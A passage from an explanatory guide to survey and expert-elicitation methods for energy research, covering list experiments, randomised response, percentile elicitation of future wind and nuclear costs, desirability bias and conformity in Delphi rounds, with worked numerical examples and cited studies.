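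A direct question gives a more precise estimate than a list experiment, but the estimate is biased if people lie. Suppose the true share is 40 per cent and half of those people deny it when asked directly. The direct question then gives about 20 per cent, which is 20 points too low. The list experiment is unbiased if everyone answers it honestly, but with 100 experts its standard error is also 20 points. The two methods are therefore about equally inaccurate at this sample size, even when half of the people concerned lie in response to the direct question.

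Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, show how to gain some precision by using both methods. The team also asks everyone directly, accepts the admissions, and uses the list only for those who deny:

estimated share = share who admit it + share who deny it × difference in mean counts among those who deny it

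If 30 per cent admit it and the difference among the others is 0.2, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2, or 44 per cent. In the panel of 100, the interval narrows from ±39 to about ±34 points, which is still too wide to be useful. Choosing harmless statements that seldom go together helps more. If this reduces the standard deviation of the counts to 0.6, the interval for the ordinary list experiment is about ±24 points.

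List experiments assume that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others, and that people count it honestly when it applies. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) shows that the estimate remains biased if some respondents misreport even within the list. Aronow and colleagues offer a test. Among people who admit the behaviour directly, the sensitive statement should raise the mean count by exactly 1. With 30 such people in the panel, however, the margin of error on that increase is about 0.7, so the test would detect only a large failure.

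List experiments usually produce higher estimates of sensitive behaviour than direct questions, which researchers often take as a sign of greater honesty. But confused respondents can also raise the estimate. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and in both, direct questions were more accurate. One was the survey of Ugandan firms, where about 18 per cent of the firms that reported tax evasion in the list format had not evaded any, compared with 5 per cent for the direct question. The other was about voting, and some people seem to have given a plausible number without working it out.

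The list format also does not deter strategic answers. A lobbyist who wants a survey to show that permit delays are stopping projects can add one to the count they report.

### Randomised response

In randomised response, chance decides whether a person answers the question at all. Each expert privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully whether they have publicly given a forecast more optimistic than they believed, and those who get tails say "yes" regardless. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about any individual. Since half of the panel say "yes" because of the coin, the team can work out the true share:

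true share = 2 × share who say "yes" − 1

If 70 of 100 experts say "yes", the estimate is 40 per cent. The table compares the 95 per cent intervals of the three methods, assuming a true share of 50 per cent, honest answers and a standard deviation of 1 in the list counts.

| Total respondents | Direct question | Randomised response | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | ±17 points | ±39 points |
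| 400 | ±5 points | ±8 points | ±20 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±5 points | ±12 points |

Randomised response is much more precise than a list experiment, but it requires some innocent people to say "yes" to something embarrassing, and some refuse. If one in ten of those who get tails says "no" anyway, the estimate falls by 10 percentage points. Bursztyn and colleagues describe experiments in which more than 79 per cent of respondents said they had fully understood the procedure, but fewer than 23 per cent trusted it to keep their answers anonymous. Engineers and economists might be more trusting because they can check the arithmetic, but they might also wonder why a survey about energy forecasts needs such elaborate precautions.

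A review of earlier studies found that randomised response raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average. But accuracy varied widely where researchers could compare the estimates with true records, and one version of the method produced an estimated share below zero.

For a panel of about a hundred experts, the best choice is usually a direct question that people answer alone, with a believable promise of confidentiality. Randomised response is worth trying if a pilot shows that respondents accept the coin toss and the team expects answers to a direct question to be off by well over 10 percentage points. List experiments are better suited to surveys of a thousand or more people, such as residents near a planned power line who may not want to admit that they would accept it. If respondents could lose their jobs should their answers become known, and the team cannot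 protect them, it should leave the question out.

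## Asking experts for future costs and other uncertain numbers

Even an honest expert can give a poor estimate, because future costs are hard to predict and most people underestimate how wrong they might be. If a modeller asks what offshore wind power will cost in 2040 and the expert says only "€60 per megawatt-hour", the modeller doesn't know whether €40 or €90 would surprise the expert.

Energy researchers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining judgements of uncertain quantities. They usually ask each expert for three percentiles. For a future cost, P10 is the best case, with only a 10 per cent chance, in the expert's judgement, that the true cost will be lower. The true cost is equally likely to be above or below P50, and has only a 10 per cent chance of being above P90.

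If experts judge their uncertainty well, the true value will lie between their P10 and P90 estimates about eight times in ten. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow to contain the true value that often. Anchoring often contributes, because people who start from one figure tend not to move far enough from it.

### The procedure, step by step

The table shows how a team could ask about offshore wind in 2040.

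| Step | Example | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Define the quantity and its conditions | The average cost per megawatt-hour, over its lifetime, of a typical North Sea wind farm that opens in 2040, in 2025 euros, without the grid connection, if public research funding stays at today's level | Misunderstanding |
| Supply background evidence | Costs of recent projects from several sources, including the cheapest and the most expensive | Misunderstanding, and reliance on whatever comes to mind |
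| Ask for the extremes before the middle | "What cost is so low that you see only a 10 per cent chance of a lower one?" Then the high end, then the middle | Anchoring |
| Ask what could put the value outside the range | "Imagine that it is 2040 and the cost is below your lowest figure. What happened?" | Overconfidence |
| Show the answer back | A graph of the three figures next to today's cost | Misunderstanding |
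| Allow revision | "Would you like to change any of these figures?" | Whatever the earlier steps have brought to light |

The definition has to be this detailed because experts use the same words differently. Wiser and Seel note that people in the wind industry disagree even on whether a project's capital cost includes the grid connection.

Percentiles can also confuse respondents. In a second wind survey five years later, respondents built up the cost of electricity from five inputs, such as construction cost and lifetime. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) explain that they feared people would enter a 10th percentile for each input. If the inputs were independent, the chance of all five turning out that well would be 1 in 100,000, so the resulting cost would be far more extreme than a true 10th percentile.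 The survey included optional questions about the reasons for each estimate, and 73 of the 140 respondents answered at least one. Many had clearly understood the task, though a few seemed to be describing differences between projects instead of uncertainty about the future. Respondents who skipped these questions may have understood the task less well.

An expert's answer can be impossible to interpret if the question doesn't state which conditions to assume. *Energy technology expert elicitations* (Bistline, 2013) discusses a survey in which experts expected new nuclear reactors to cost more in 2030 than they did when the survey was taken. The experts might have been thinking of steel prices, stricter regulation or lost construction skills, and researchers couldn't tell which without a follow-up question.

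Bistline interviewed four experts, for an average of three hours each, about how efficient gas turbines would be in 2025. One expert gave inconsistent figures because of a misunderstanding about cumulative probabilities, and the two of them corrected the error during the interview. In the online wind survey, some respondents' low-cost estimates were higher than their median estimates, perhaps because of a browser problem. The team had to write to them afterwards and delete any remaining inconsistencies.

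### Anchors that researchers supply

Background evidence helps experts recall more than their latest project, but they may anchor on any figure in it. The 2015 wind survey gave respondents a default figure for the cost of wind power in 2014 and let them replace it with their own, but about 80 per cent kept the default.

Many of the experts who kept the default may have agreed with it, and others probably just wanted to finish sooner, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure anchoring. It does show how easily one number can spread through a survey. Suppose the default is €80, and an expert who would otherwise have answered €70 expects costs to fall by 24 per cent. Accepting the default raises the forecast from about €53 to about €61. The percentage change is unaffected, which is a good reason to publish percentage changes as well as absolute costs. In 2020, the researchers dropped the default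 and required everyone to enter their own baseline.

Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop experts from creating their own anchor. Someone who has just written down €60 will probably build the range around it. The 2015 wind survey and an online survey on nuclear costs by researchers at Harvard both used this order, but neither compared it with the reverse. The most direct evidence comes from four experts Bistline interviewed, who said afterwards that without the interviewer they would have picked one value and extrapolated from it. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a few people's accounts of their own thinking. Still, asking for the extremes first takes no extra effort, and an online survey could easily test it by randomising the order.

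Showing experts their earlier answers can also anchor their later ones. The 2015 survey displayed each expert's figures for 2014 and 2030 on a graph, then asked for figures for 2020 and 2050 on the same graph. This helped experts notice inconsistencies, but it may also have tempted them to choose figures that fit a smooth line through their earlier points.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Warning experts about overconfidence is not enough. Bistline points out that people remain overconfident even when they know about the problem, so an information packet may change little. Having experts explain how they could be wrong seems more promising. One of the turbine experts thought of injecting supercritical water into the combustor only after hearing the same question in three forms, and then raised the efficiency estimate. An expert filling in a form alone would probably have stopped after the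 first version.

Calibration questions, which have known answers that the expert is unlikely to remember exactly, can show experts their own overconfidence before the real questions begin. Bistline asked first about almanac facts and then about gas turbines. For three of the four experts, more than twice the expected number of true values fell outside the P10–P90 range. With ten such questions, a well-calibrated expert would miss two on average and five or more only about 3 per cent of the time, so such results from three of four experts are unlikely to be due to chance.

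An energy team could, for instance, ask experts for the average capacity factor (output as a share of the maximum possible) of new onshore wind farms in Brazil in 2025. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), puts it at 50 per cent. Questions close to the expert's field are better than general-knowledge questions, since someone may be overconfident about the length of the Danube but careful about turbines. Even so, these questions test how well experts judge the limits of their knowledge about the present, and an expert who does this well may still make poor estimates for 2040.

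Some researchers also use calibration questions to give better-calibrated experts more weight in the average. Ten questions are too few to distinguish between experts with similar calibration, because even a well-calibrated expert will miss four or more about one time in eight. Bistline chose the experts carefully and then weighted them equally, citing evidence that simple averages do as well as more complicated methods.

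### Do interviews produce wider ranges?

If an interviewer's questions reduce overconfidence, experts should give wider ranges in person than online or by post. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, looked for this difference in 16 elicitations with 169 experts. All of them concerned costs in 2030, for nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, or carbon capture. To compare technologies with very different costs, they divided the width of each range by its middle value:

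uncertainty range = (P90 − P10) ÷ P50

Ranges that experts gave in person were 33 per cent wider on average, after adjusting for the technology, the expert's employer and region, and the research funding that the question assumed. They were 37 per cent wider for solar and 58 per cent wider for nuclear power. For electricity from biomass, the difference was only 8 per cent and not statistically significant.

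The ranges experts gave in person were wider mainly because their best-case costs for solar, nuclear and biofuels were lower. Their worst-case costs were no higher. Nemet and colleagues infer that interviewers get experts to consider more technological possibilities, but not more obstacles. The turbine expert who remembered water injection fits this pattern.

Suppose an expert's P10, P50 and P90 are €40, €60 and €90 per megawatt-hour. The uncertainty range is the gap between P10 and P90 divided by P50, which is 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83. Widening it by 33 per cent gives 1.11, or a gap of €66.50. If P50 and P90 stay the same, P10 falls to about €23.50. Lowering the best-case cost from €40 to €23.50 could change the results of a model that uses the full range of costs.

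Other changes can produce the same ratio. Raising P90 to €106.50 also gives 1.11, as does lowering P50 to €45 with the other two percentiles unchanged. Researchers should therefore publish all three percentiles, not just the ratio.

### Why the comparison is not an experiment

Research teams did not randomly assign these experts to an interview or a form. Each team chose one format for its whole survey, and most teams used the same format every time. All five Harvard surveys were conducted remotely, while every survey by the University of Massachusetts and Carnegie Mellon University is coded as in-person in the data. FEEM, an Italian research institute, held interviews on three technologies and used an online survey for nuclear power.

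For four of the five technologies, the comparison is therefore between Harvard and the other teams. If Harvard's background material or choice of experts led to narrower ranges, this would appear in the analysis as an effect of the format. The Massachusetts team also asked a different kind of question, about the probability of reaching certain cost targets, and converted the answers into percentiles. The sample included 169 experts, but the format varied only between the 16 surveys, which four teams conducted.

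Published accounts differ on which surveys were in-person. Nemet and colleagues count the Massachusetts surveys on nuclear and solar power and Carnegie Mellon's solar survey as in-person, but Bistline's overview lists the first two as postal or online and the third as a mixture of formats. These three surveys account for nearly a third of the estimates that Nemet and colleagues count as in-person.

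The experts may also have differed from the start, because, as Nemet and colleagues acknowledge, people willing to do a long interview may already take a broader view of uncertainty. Suppose broad thinkers give uncertainty ranges of 1.25 and everyone else gives 0.5. If broad thinkers make up a third of online respondents and two-thirds of interviewees, the average range is 0.75 online and 1.0 in interviews. The interview average is 33 per cent higher even though the interviews changed nobody's answer.

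A team running a proper test would recruit experts who accept either format before assigning them to one at random. If the logarithms of the experts' uncertainty ranges had a standard deviation of 0.5, the team would need about 95 experts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 33 per cent difference. Interviewing half of them for three hours each is a lot of work. A large online survey could get part of the answer with less work, and also improve its forecasts, by phoning a random third of its respondents, asking what could put the cost outside their range, and recording how far they revise the range.

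Wider ranges are not necessarily better. Because all 16 elicitations asked about 2030, researchers can soon check whether the ranges given in person contained the actual costs more often, though with only five technologies the result will be suggestive at best.

The evidence so far makes it plausible that interviews reduce overconfidence, but the 33 per cent figure cannot be used to correct the results of online surveys. For a study with a dozen experts, interviews are worth the effort. A survey of hundreds has to be online, where it matters even more that the questionnaire asks about values outside the range, because no interviewer will.

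### Employers and regions

In the same analysis, academics gave ranges about 12 per cent wider than experts in the private sector did, mostly because of their estimates for nuclear power. People working in industry may know more about current projects, or they may find it harder to imagine that things could go differently. European experts gave ranges about 12 per cent narrower than Americans did, mostly because of their estimates for biofuels.

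Neither academics nor industry experts were consistently more optimistic. Academics gave lower best-case costs than industry experts for nuclear power but higher ones for biofuels, and the two groups barely differed on solar power. A team therefore cannot subtract a standard "industry bias" from its results. It also should not recruit only American academics to get wider ranges, because they might all overlook the same thing. Nemet and colleagues recommend a mixed panel, which also lets readers see where the groups disagree.

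### Two surveys of wind costs

Experts' forecasts of wind costs are a rare case in which a large elicitation can be compared with actual costs. The 2015 survey had 163 respondents, and the median respondent spent 49 minutes on the questionnaire, far less than Bistline's three hours. In 2020, the researchers invited 645 experts to another survey, and 140 replied.

Experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half of what the 2015 respondents had expected. Their forecasts were 43 per cent lower for onshore wind, 54 per cent lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed and 45 per cent lower for floating ones. But the two groups expected similar percentage declines. The 2015 respondents expected costs to fall by 35 to 41 per cent by 2050, depending on the type of wind power, and the 2020 respondents expected them to fall by 37 to 49 per cent. Most of the difference between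 the forecasts arose because costs had dropped so much between the surveys that the 2020 respondents started from a much lower base.

Experts may have anchored on today's cost and taken off a customary third or so, or they may have reasonably believed that costs fall by a similar percentage over each long period. Either would produce these results, so the two surveys cannot distinguish between the explanations.

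In a 2015 survey, the experts whom the organisers classed as "leading" expected the cost of onshore wind to fall by 27 per cent by 2030, compared with 24 per cent among the others. For fixed offshore wind, they expected a fall of 35 per cent, compared with 29 per cent. The leading experts' offshore forecasts were also more accurate over the next five years. In 2020, the organisers invited a much larger leading group of 184 people, of whom 55 replied. *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports that this group expected onshore costs to fall by 29 per cent by 2035, compared with 24 per cent among the rest. For fixed offshore wind, the two groups expected falls of 35 and 34 per cent. The leading experts' views did not differ significantly from those of the full sample. The gap for fixed offshore wind may have narrowed because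 the "leading" label had become less exclusive, but that would not explain why the onshore gap grew slightly.

### The forecasts and the actual costs

The next table compares the onshore forecasts with changes calculated from the cost data of Dardour and colleagues. Experts saw only a 10 per cent chance that costs would be lower than in the low-cost scenario.

| Onshore wind | Period | Fall in cost |
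|---|---|---|
| 2015 survey, median scenario | 2014–2030 | 24% |
| 2015 survey, low-cost scenario | 2014–2030 | 44% |
| 2020 survey, median scenario | 2019–2035 | 27% |
| Actual, world | 2014–2025 | 63% |
| Actual, world | 2019–2025 | 33% |
| Actual, Europe | 2015–2025 | 43% |
| Actual, United States | 2015–2025 | 34% |

Both surveys look far too cautious when compared with the global average cost, but respondents gave estimates for the region they knew best, which was usually Europe or North America. By 2025, the global average had already fallen by more than the 53 per cent that the 2015 respondents expected by 2050 in the low-cost scenario. China built about three-quarters of the world's new wind capacity in 2025, at very low cost. Without China, the average cost of new onshore wind power that year was $51 per megawatt-hour instead of $33.

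The regional figures are therefore a fairer test. A straight line between the 2015 survey's median forecasts for 2020 and 2030 gives a 17 per cent decline by 2025. Costs fell by twice as much in the United States and by even more in Europe, although the actual figures start a year later than the forecasts. The experts were too cautious, but the declines did not exceed the one in the low-cost scenario for 2030.

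It is too early to judge the 2020 survey in the same way. The global average cost has been almost flat since about 2022, and costs rose in Germany and the United States in 2025, so forecasts that look too cautious now may look about right by 2035.

Offshore costs also fell faster than experts had predicted. The 2015 respondents expected a decline of 10 per cent by 2020 for fixed turbines, but Wiser and colleagues cite estimates of an actual decline of 28 to 49 per cent by 2019. In 2025, new offshore wind power cost $78 per megawatt-hour on average, but $49 in China and $141 in the United States, so a global average is again a poor guide to costs in any one expert's region.

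### Forecast errors and response bias

The gap between a forecast and the outcome is the sum of an error of judgement and any response bias:

outcome − answer = (outcome − belief) + (belief − answer)

Suppose a wind developer privately expected costs to fall by 15 per cent but reported 24 per cent to make the industry look promising, and costs then fell by 43 per cent. The reported forecast would be biased towards optimism but still turn out too pessimistic. Experts in the wind surveys may therefore have exaggerated expected cost reductions to promote their own technology, but not by enough to offset their caution, since costs fell faster than they said.

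Most of the error seems to have been in the experts' beliefs. Other forecasts from the time, including engineering studies and extrapolations of past trends, were about as inaccurate. The 2015 respondents also underestimated how fast turbines would grow, which they had no obvious reason to do deliberately. By 2019, turbine capacity had already grown by 44 to 48 per cent of the increase they expected by 2030, in less than a third of the time.

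Part of the error arose because the experts were told to ignore changes in interest rates and steel prices, both of which then fell. Adjusting for this narrows the gap for onshore wind by only about 5 per cent of the cost. The actual fall in costs is also uncertain. Wiser and colleagues cite estimates that onshore costs fell by 28 to 36 per cent between 2014 and 2019, while the newer global data imply 44 per cent.

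Differences between groups of experts show no clear pattern of strategic answers here. In 2015, equipment manufacturers expected the cost of fixed offshore wind to fall by just 9 per cent by 2030, while developers and others who build or finance wind farms expected a fall of 36 per cent. In 2020, the manufacturers expected a fall of 43 per cent by 2035 and the developers 28 per cent. If manufacturers had a lasting interest in appearing cautious, the order should not have reversed. The 2020 groups contained only 9 manufacturers and 15 developers, so chance may explain much of the reversal. Wiser and colleagues found no relationship between the type of organisation and the accuracy of the 2015 forecasts.

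Forecast errors are evidence of overconfidence, but weaker evidence than the number of respondents suggests. Costs fell below the low-cost (P10) estimates of the vast majority of the 2015 experts, who had given this a 10 per cent chance. But all of them were predicting the same few outcomes, so when 100 experts miss the same unexpected fall in costs, it is closer to one surprise than to 100. Even well-calibrated experts should see a cost below their P10 one time in ten. More accurate respondents had been more optimistic and had given wider ranges, but this finding rests on the same few outcomes and may not hold for a technology whose costs rise.

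To measure anchoring or overconfidence properly, researchers need either many separate outcomes or an experiment. The 2015 survey could have given a random half of its experts the default baseline and asked the other half for their own. This split-ballot experiment would have shown how much the default shifted the answers before the 2030 outcomes were known.

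## Asking how likely future developments are, and running Delphi rounds

Scenario builders need to forecast events as well as costs. A ban on new gas boilers in 2035, for instance, could change a country's heating demand more than an error in the expected price of heat pumps. Researchers write such events as projections, which are short statements about a future year, and ask experts how probable each one is. Asking for a percentage is best, because one engineer may use "likely" for a 55 per cent chance and another for 90.

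Many surveys also ask how desirable the event would be. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) lists probability, impact and desirability as the traditional questions. Gaps between what experts want and what they expect can be useful to policymakers. In *Options for making responsive future strategy to foster sustainability transitions*, Mangelkramer (2024) had 21 experts on German farming and food rate 15 statements, then selected three with such gaps and asked the experts what could be done about them. In an energy survey, a technology that experts want but do not expect, such as cheap seasonal heat storage, might be a good candidate for public support.

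When experts rate both the likelihood and the desirability of a development, each rating can bias the other. An expert who strongly wants cheap heat storage may overrate its chances, and one who has just given it a 10 per cent chance may rate it as less desirable because wanting it seems pointless. Both errors shrink the gap between likelihood and desirability that the researchers are looking for. It helps to ask "If this happened, would it be good or bad for the country?" and to collect all the probabilities before any of the desirability ratings.

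### Hope and expectation

Desirability bias means judging an event more likely because one wants it to happen. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, looked for it in six Delphi studies. Participants gave higher probabilities to projections they rated as desirable, and lower probabilities to those they rated as undesirable, than to those they rated as neutral. The bias is most likely to distort a panel's overall estimate when most members want the same thing, because their errors then don't average out.

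Ecken and colleagues propose adjusting the probabilities afterwards, using each expert's desirability ratings. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose experts rate desirability from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral, and each extra point goes with a probability that is 6 percentage points higher. Then:

adjusted probability = stated probability − 6 × (desirability − 3)

If a panel gives a projection an average probability of 62 per cent and an average desirability of 4.5, the adjusted probability is 53 per cent. A team that builds its main scenario from projections with probabilities above 60 per cent would then leave this one out. Beiderbeck and colleagues applied the full procedure to their own survey and found it laborious. They recommend simpler methods, such as checking how strongly the probability and desirability ratings correlate.

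Hope and expectation can be linked for reasons other than error, though all these methods treat the link as an error. People may favour what they think will work. A planner who expects small nuclear reactors to stay within budget, for example, has a reason to support them. Knowledge can also influence both answers, as when an engineer has seen good results from a pilot plant that other panel members haven't heard of. Desirable events may also be more likely to happen, because governments fund them and companies work on them.

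If such causes accounted for half of the 6-point slope in the example, the correct adjusted figure would be 57.5 per cent instead of 53. The adjusted figure is therefore better used to show how much the result could depend on wishful thinking than to replace the original.

Researchers can test the adjustment by comparing the stated and adjusted probabilities with what eventually happens. The adjusted ones should be more accurate if hope distorts the forecasts, but less accurate if the link between hopes and forecasts mostly reflects knowledge, because the adjustment then removes information. This test requires many projections and a long wait. A laboratory experiment is quicker, since researchers can randomly assign people to receive a prize either if an event happens or if it doesn't, but a small prize gives people much less of a stake in the outcome than a career spent on fusion does.

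### Are the top experts too optimistic?

People who know most about a technology often have the strongest reasons to want it to succeed. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) compared respondents to the 1993 German and 1998 Austrian technology Delphis by how they rated their own knowledge. Those who rated their knowledge higher gave more optimistic answers. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, particularly about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was and whether their country could lead in exploiting it commercially.

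Tichy attributes this optimism to experts being involved in their field and underestimating how hard it is to get an innovation built and adopted. The optimism was stronger for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. This fits the explanation, since the obstacles to an innovation such as a new electricity tariff arise mostly outside the laboratory.

In 2002, however, it was too early to check most of these forecasts against events, and a difference in optimism between groups does not show which group is wrong. In the 2015 wind survey, the leading experts, who were more optimistic, also made more accurate offshore forecasts. Tichy still considers self-rating suitable for selecting experts, but recommends mixing specialists with people who know less about the subject and have other affiliations.

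### How the wording of a projection changes the answers

Consider two projections about hydrogen:

- "Hydrogen plays an important role in the energy system of 2040."
- "In 2040, hydrogen supplies at least 10 per cent of the energy that the country's industry uses."

Almost any expert could give the first projection a probability of 60 or 70 per cent, because "important" can mean whatever the expert likes. One expert might give the second projection 5 per cent and another 80. The second is better because it reveals a disagreement that the first hides.

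In *Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys*, Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues (2021) found that abstract language and long questions were associated with less extreme ratings and less variation between experts. They analysed about 32,000 answers from 33 Delphi studies, with almost 2,000 experts from more than 50 countries, according to Steinbeis-SIBE's *Meta study on the Delphi method published*. Vague wording could therefore narrow the spread of answers, which a team might mistake for consensus.

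The projections being compared cover different subjects, and experts may also hold moderate views on the subjects that call for abstract language. A split-ballot experiment with a vague and a precise version of the same projection would isolate the effect of the wording.

The psychological explanation is also less secure than it was in 2021. Markmann and colleagues draw on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space or in other ways. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's basic predictions with 11,775 people and found little support. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The pattern in the Delphi answers doesn't depend on the theory, though. Experts who are unsure what a projection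 means may choose a moderate number to be safe.

Precise questions are usually longer, which is a problem if long questions also reduce the differences between answers. The solution is to keep the numbers and dates and cut the background, starting with reasons, because they turn one claim into two. Karlheinz Steinmüller, of the foresight consultancy Z_punkt, gives a deliberately bad example in which Germans are much healthier in 2030 because a basic income lets them eat well.

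An energy survey team might make the same mistake by asking how likely this statement is to come true: "In 2040, hydrogen heats a fifth of homes because a high carbon price has made gas unaffordable." Suppose an expert sees a 20 per cent chance that hydrogen heats that many homes, and thinks the carbon price would be the cause in half of those cases. The expert should answer 10 per cent, but will say 20 if they ignore the reason. The team should ask separately how likely the high carbon price is, and how likely hydrogen heating is with and without it. Scenario builders also need those conditional answers to work out which developments go together.

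The answer format can also combine several questions into one. Mangelkramer measured probability by asking when a change would happen, with options from "2022–2032" to "never". An expert who sees a 40 per cent chance of a change by 2032, and almost none after that, cannot express this by ticking a period.

### One answer through two rounds

Delphi surveys give experts a chance to correct their first answers. Suppose the projection is "In 2040, hydrogen-based plants produce at least half of the country's steel." In the first round, an expert on electricity markets puts the likelihood at 70 per cent, citing cheap wind power. A few weeks later, the expert sees that the panel's median is 45 per cent and the middle half of the answers lie between 30 and 60. Another panel member has commented that the process needs high-grade iron ore, which is scarce. The expert lowers the answer to 50 per cent.

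The change reflects learning if the expert hadn't known about the ore shortage, and conformity if the expert was merely embarrassed to be at 70 per cent when everyone else's figures were so different. In an intermediate case, the expert treats the median itself as evidence, reasoning that the steel specialists on the panel probably know better. That may be sensible for the individual, but it gives the panel no new information, because the median already includes the specialists' views.

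Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that anonymity does not remove the pressure to agree. Panel members may mistake another person's confidence for expertise when it signals status, and an apparent consensus is persuasive in itself.

Experts can also revise their answers too little between rounds. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, distinguish biases in first estimates (framing, anchoring and desirability bias) from those that arise during feedback. The latter include the bandwagon effect, or following the majority, and belief perseverance, or keeping a view despite good evidence against it. These two have opposite effects on how much experts revise their answers, so when few panel members change theirs, they may be well informed or may be ignoring good evidence.

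### Why people say they changed their scores

Researchers can separate learning from conformity by asking participants why they changed their scores. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, did so in three surveys about which outcomes cancer trials should measure. Patients and health professionals rated each outcome's importance from 1 to 9, and could explain any change that took a score across a threshold, such as from "important" to "critically important". They gave 2,298 reasons.

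The most common reason was having had time to reflect, with 482 mentions, or 23 per cent. Vicarious thinking, or considering the matter from someone else's viewpoint, was second, with 424 mentions, or 21 per cent. (These percentages must be based on a smaller total, since the counts are 21 and 18 per cent of 2,298.) People attributed about two-thirds of the vicarious thinking to seeing other participants' scores.

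Some of the benefit of a Delphi survey may come from asking the same question twice, because respondents can reflect between rounds without feedback. A team could check this by having a random group answer again without seeing any results.

Vicarious thinking makes sense for questions about values. A surgeon who learns that patients care about fatigue has good reason to rate it as more important, and an energy planner might respond in the same way to residents' views on noise. But taking the residents' viewpoint helps a planner forecast a wind farm's chances only if it reveals something about what residents will do, such as go to court.

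In all three surveys, more outcomes met the criteria for consensus in the second round than in the first. Conformity may have contributed more to this increase than respondents' stated reasons suggest, because few people will write that they gave in to the majority, and some won't have noticed that they did.

### How people respond to a majority

In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) studied people's behaviour rather than their accounts of it. In five Delphi surveys, 628 mental health professionals judged whether each of 160 to 184 items was relevant to treating schizophrenia. They then judged each item again after seeing their own earlier answer and the percentage of the panel that had called it relevant.

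Only 11 per cent of the answers changed. When at least 75 per cent of the panel had called an item relevant, support for it usually rose further. On these items, people changed nearly half of the answers that had gone against the majority, but only about 4 per cent of those that had agreed with it. When support was below 75 per cent, it usually fell, even if most of the panel had been in favour. Feedback thus seems to have widened the gap in support between items.

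The 75 per cent figure may be particular to these surveys. The researchers had told participants the final list should be as short as possible, so people may have taken moderate support as a reason to drop an item. No comparison group answered again without feedback. Still, a team that sets a consensus threshold should also publish the first-round percentages, since some projections may have reached the threshold only because of feedback.

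Barrios and colleagues found that neither professional experience nor age explained who changed their answers, but expertise seems to matter in technology forecasting. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001) examined more than 1,000 projections from a German government survey and found that the more expert respondents were, the less willing they were to move towards the average. This could improve accuracy if the average moves towards the most expert respondents. It could also mean that experts are more attached to their opinions.

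In most of the 12 fields in the German survey, respondents with less expertise were less likely to take part in the second round. Dropout can alter the average and spread of the answers without anyone changing their mind, so researchers should compare rounds using only the people who answered both. In a medical trial described in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, only 54 per cent of participants completed all three rounds. A real-time version, which shows the panel's answers within a single survey, kept 83 per cent, but fewer of its participants changed their scores after seeing the feedback.

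### Averages, distributions and arguments

The simplest feedback is an average, but it can hide a split in the panel. If 25 experts give a projection a 10 per cent chance and 25 give it 80 per cent, the mean is 45 per cent, which no expert gave. Showing the full distribution would reveal the two camps, but Beiderbeck and colleagues showed their panel only the means because they feared more statistics would introduce more bias.

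Arguments show why respondents disagree, which an average or a distribution cannot, and there is some evidence that they work better as feedback. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of research, describes another experiment that compared repeating the question, showing averages and showing reasons. Accuracy improved most with reasons, even though people who saw them were less likely to change their forecasts.

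A larger experiment with members of the public was less encouraging. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people recruited online ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. Each person then saw 6 to 18 other answers with reasons, selected so that two-thirds always contradicted the person's own. People changed only about one answer in ten, and changes for the worse were about as common as changes for the better. More open-minded people changed their answers more often, but did not become significantly more accurate.

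The participants were not experts, and a yes-or-no format leaves no room for a small adjustment, such as from 70 to 60 per cent. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions tend to change much more in real Delphi surveys. Specialists may also have better reasons to offer one another than people guessing about next month's news. A steel engineer's remark about iron ore, for example, contains a fact that an electricity economist can check.

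For an energy survey, it seems best to show the distribution of answers together with the strongest arguments on each side. Beiderbeck and colleagues included two arguments for and two against each projection from the start, and gave people separate boxes for further comments on each side. Seeing both sides encourages those who hope for an event to consider what could prevent it. The team should choose arguments for their content rather than their popularity, because ten versions of the same point would look like ten pieces of evidence. The instructions should also make clear that nobody has to change an answer, as *Participating in core outcome set development via Delphi surveys* recommends.

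In a survey with several interest groups, the team also has to decide whose answers to show participants. *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets* cites a study in which people agreed more after seeing every group's scores than after seeing only their own group's. Grid operators and wind developers might also learn from seeing each other's answers, though greater agreement alone would not prove that they had.

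### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose five experts estimate the share of homes that will have a heat pump in 2040. In the second round, each moves halfway towards the group's average without learning anything new. The true share turns out to be 65 per cent.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (%) | 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 | 25, 32.5, 40, 47.5, 55 |
| Average | 40 | 40 |
| Range of the middle half | 30 points | 15 points |
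| Error of the average | 25 points | 25 points |
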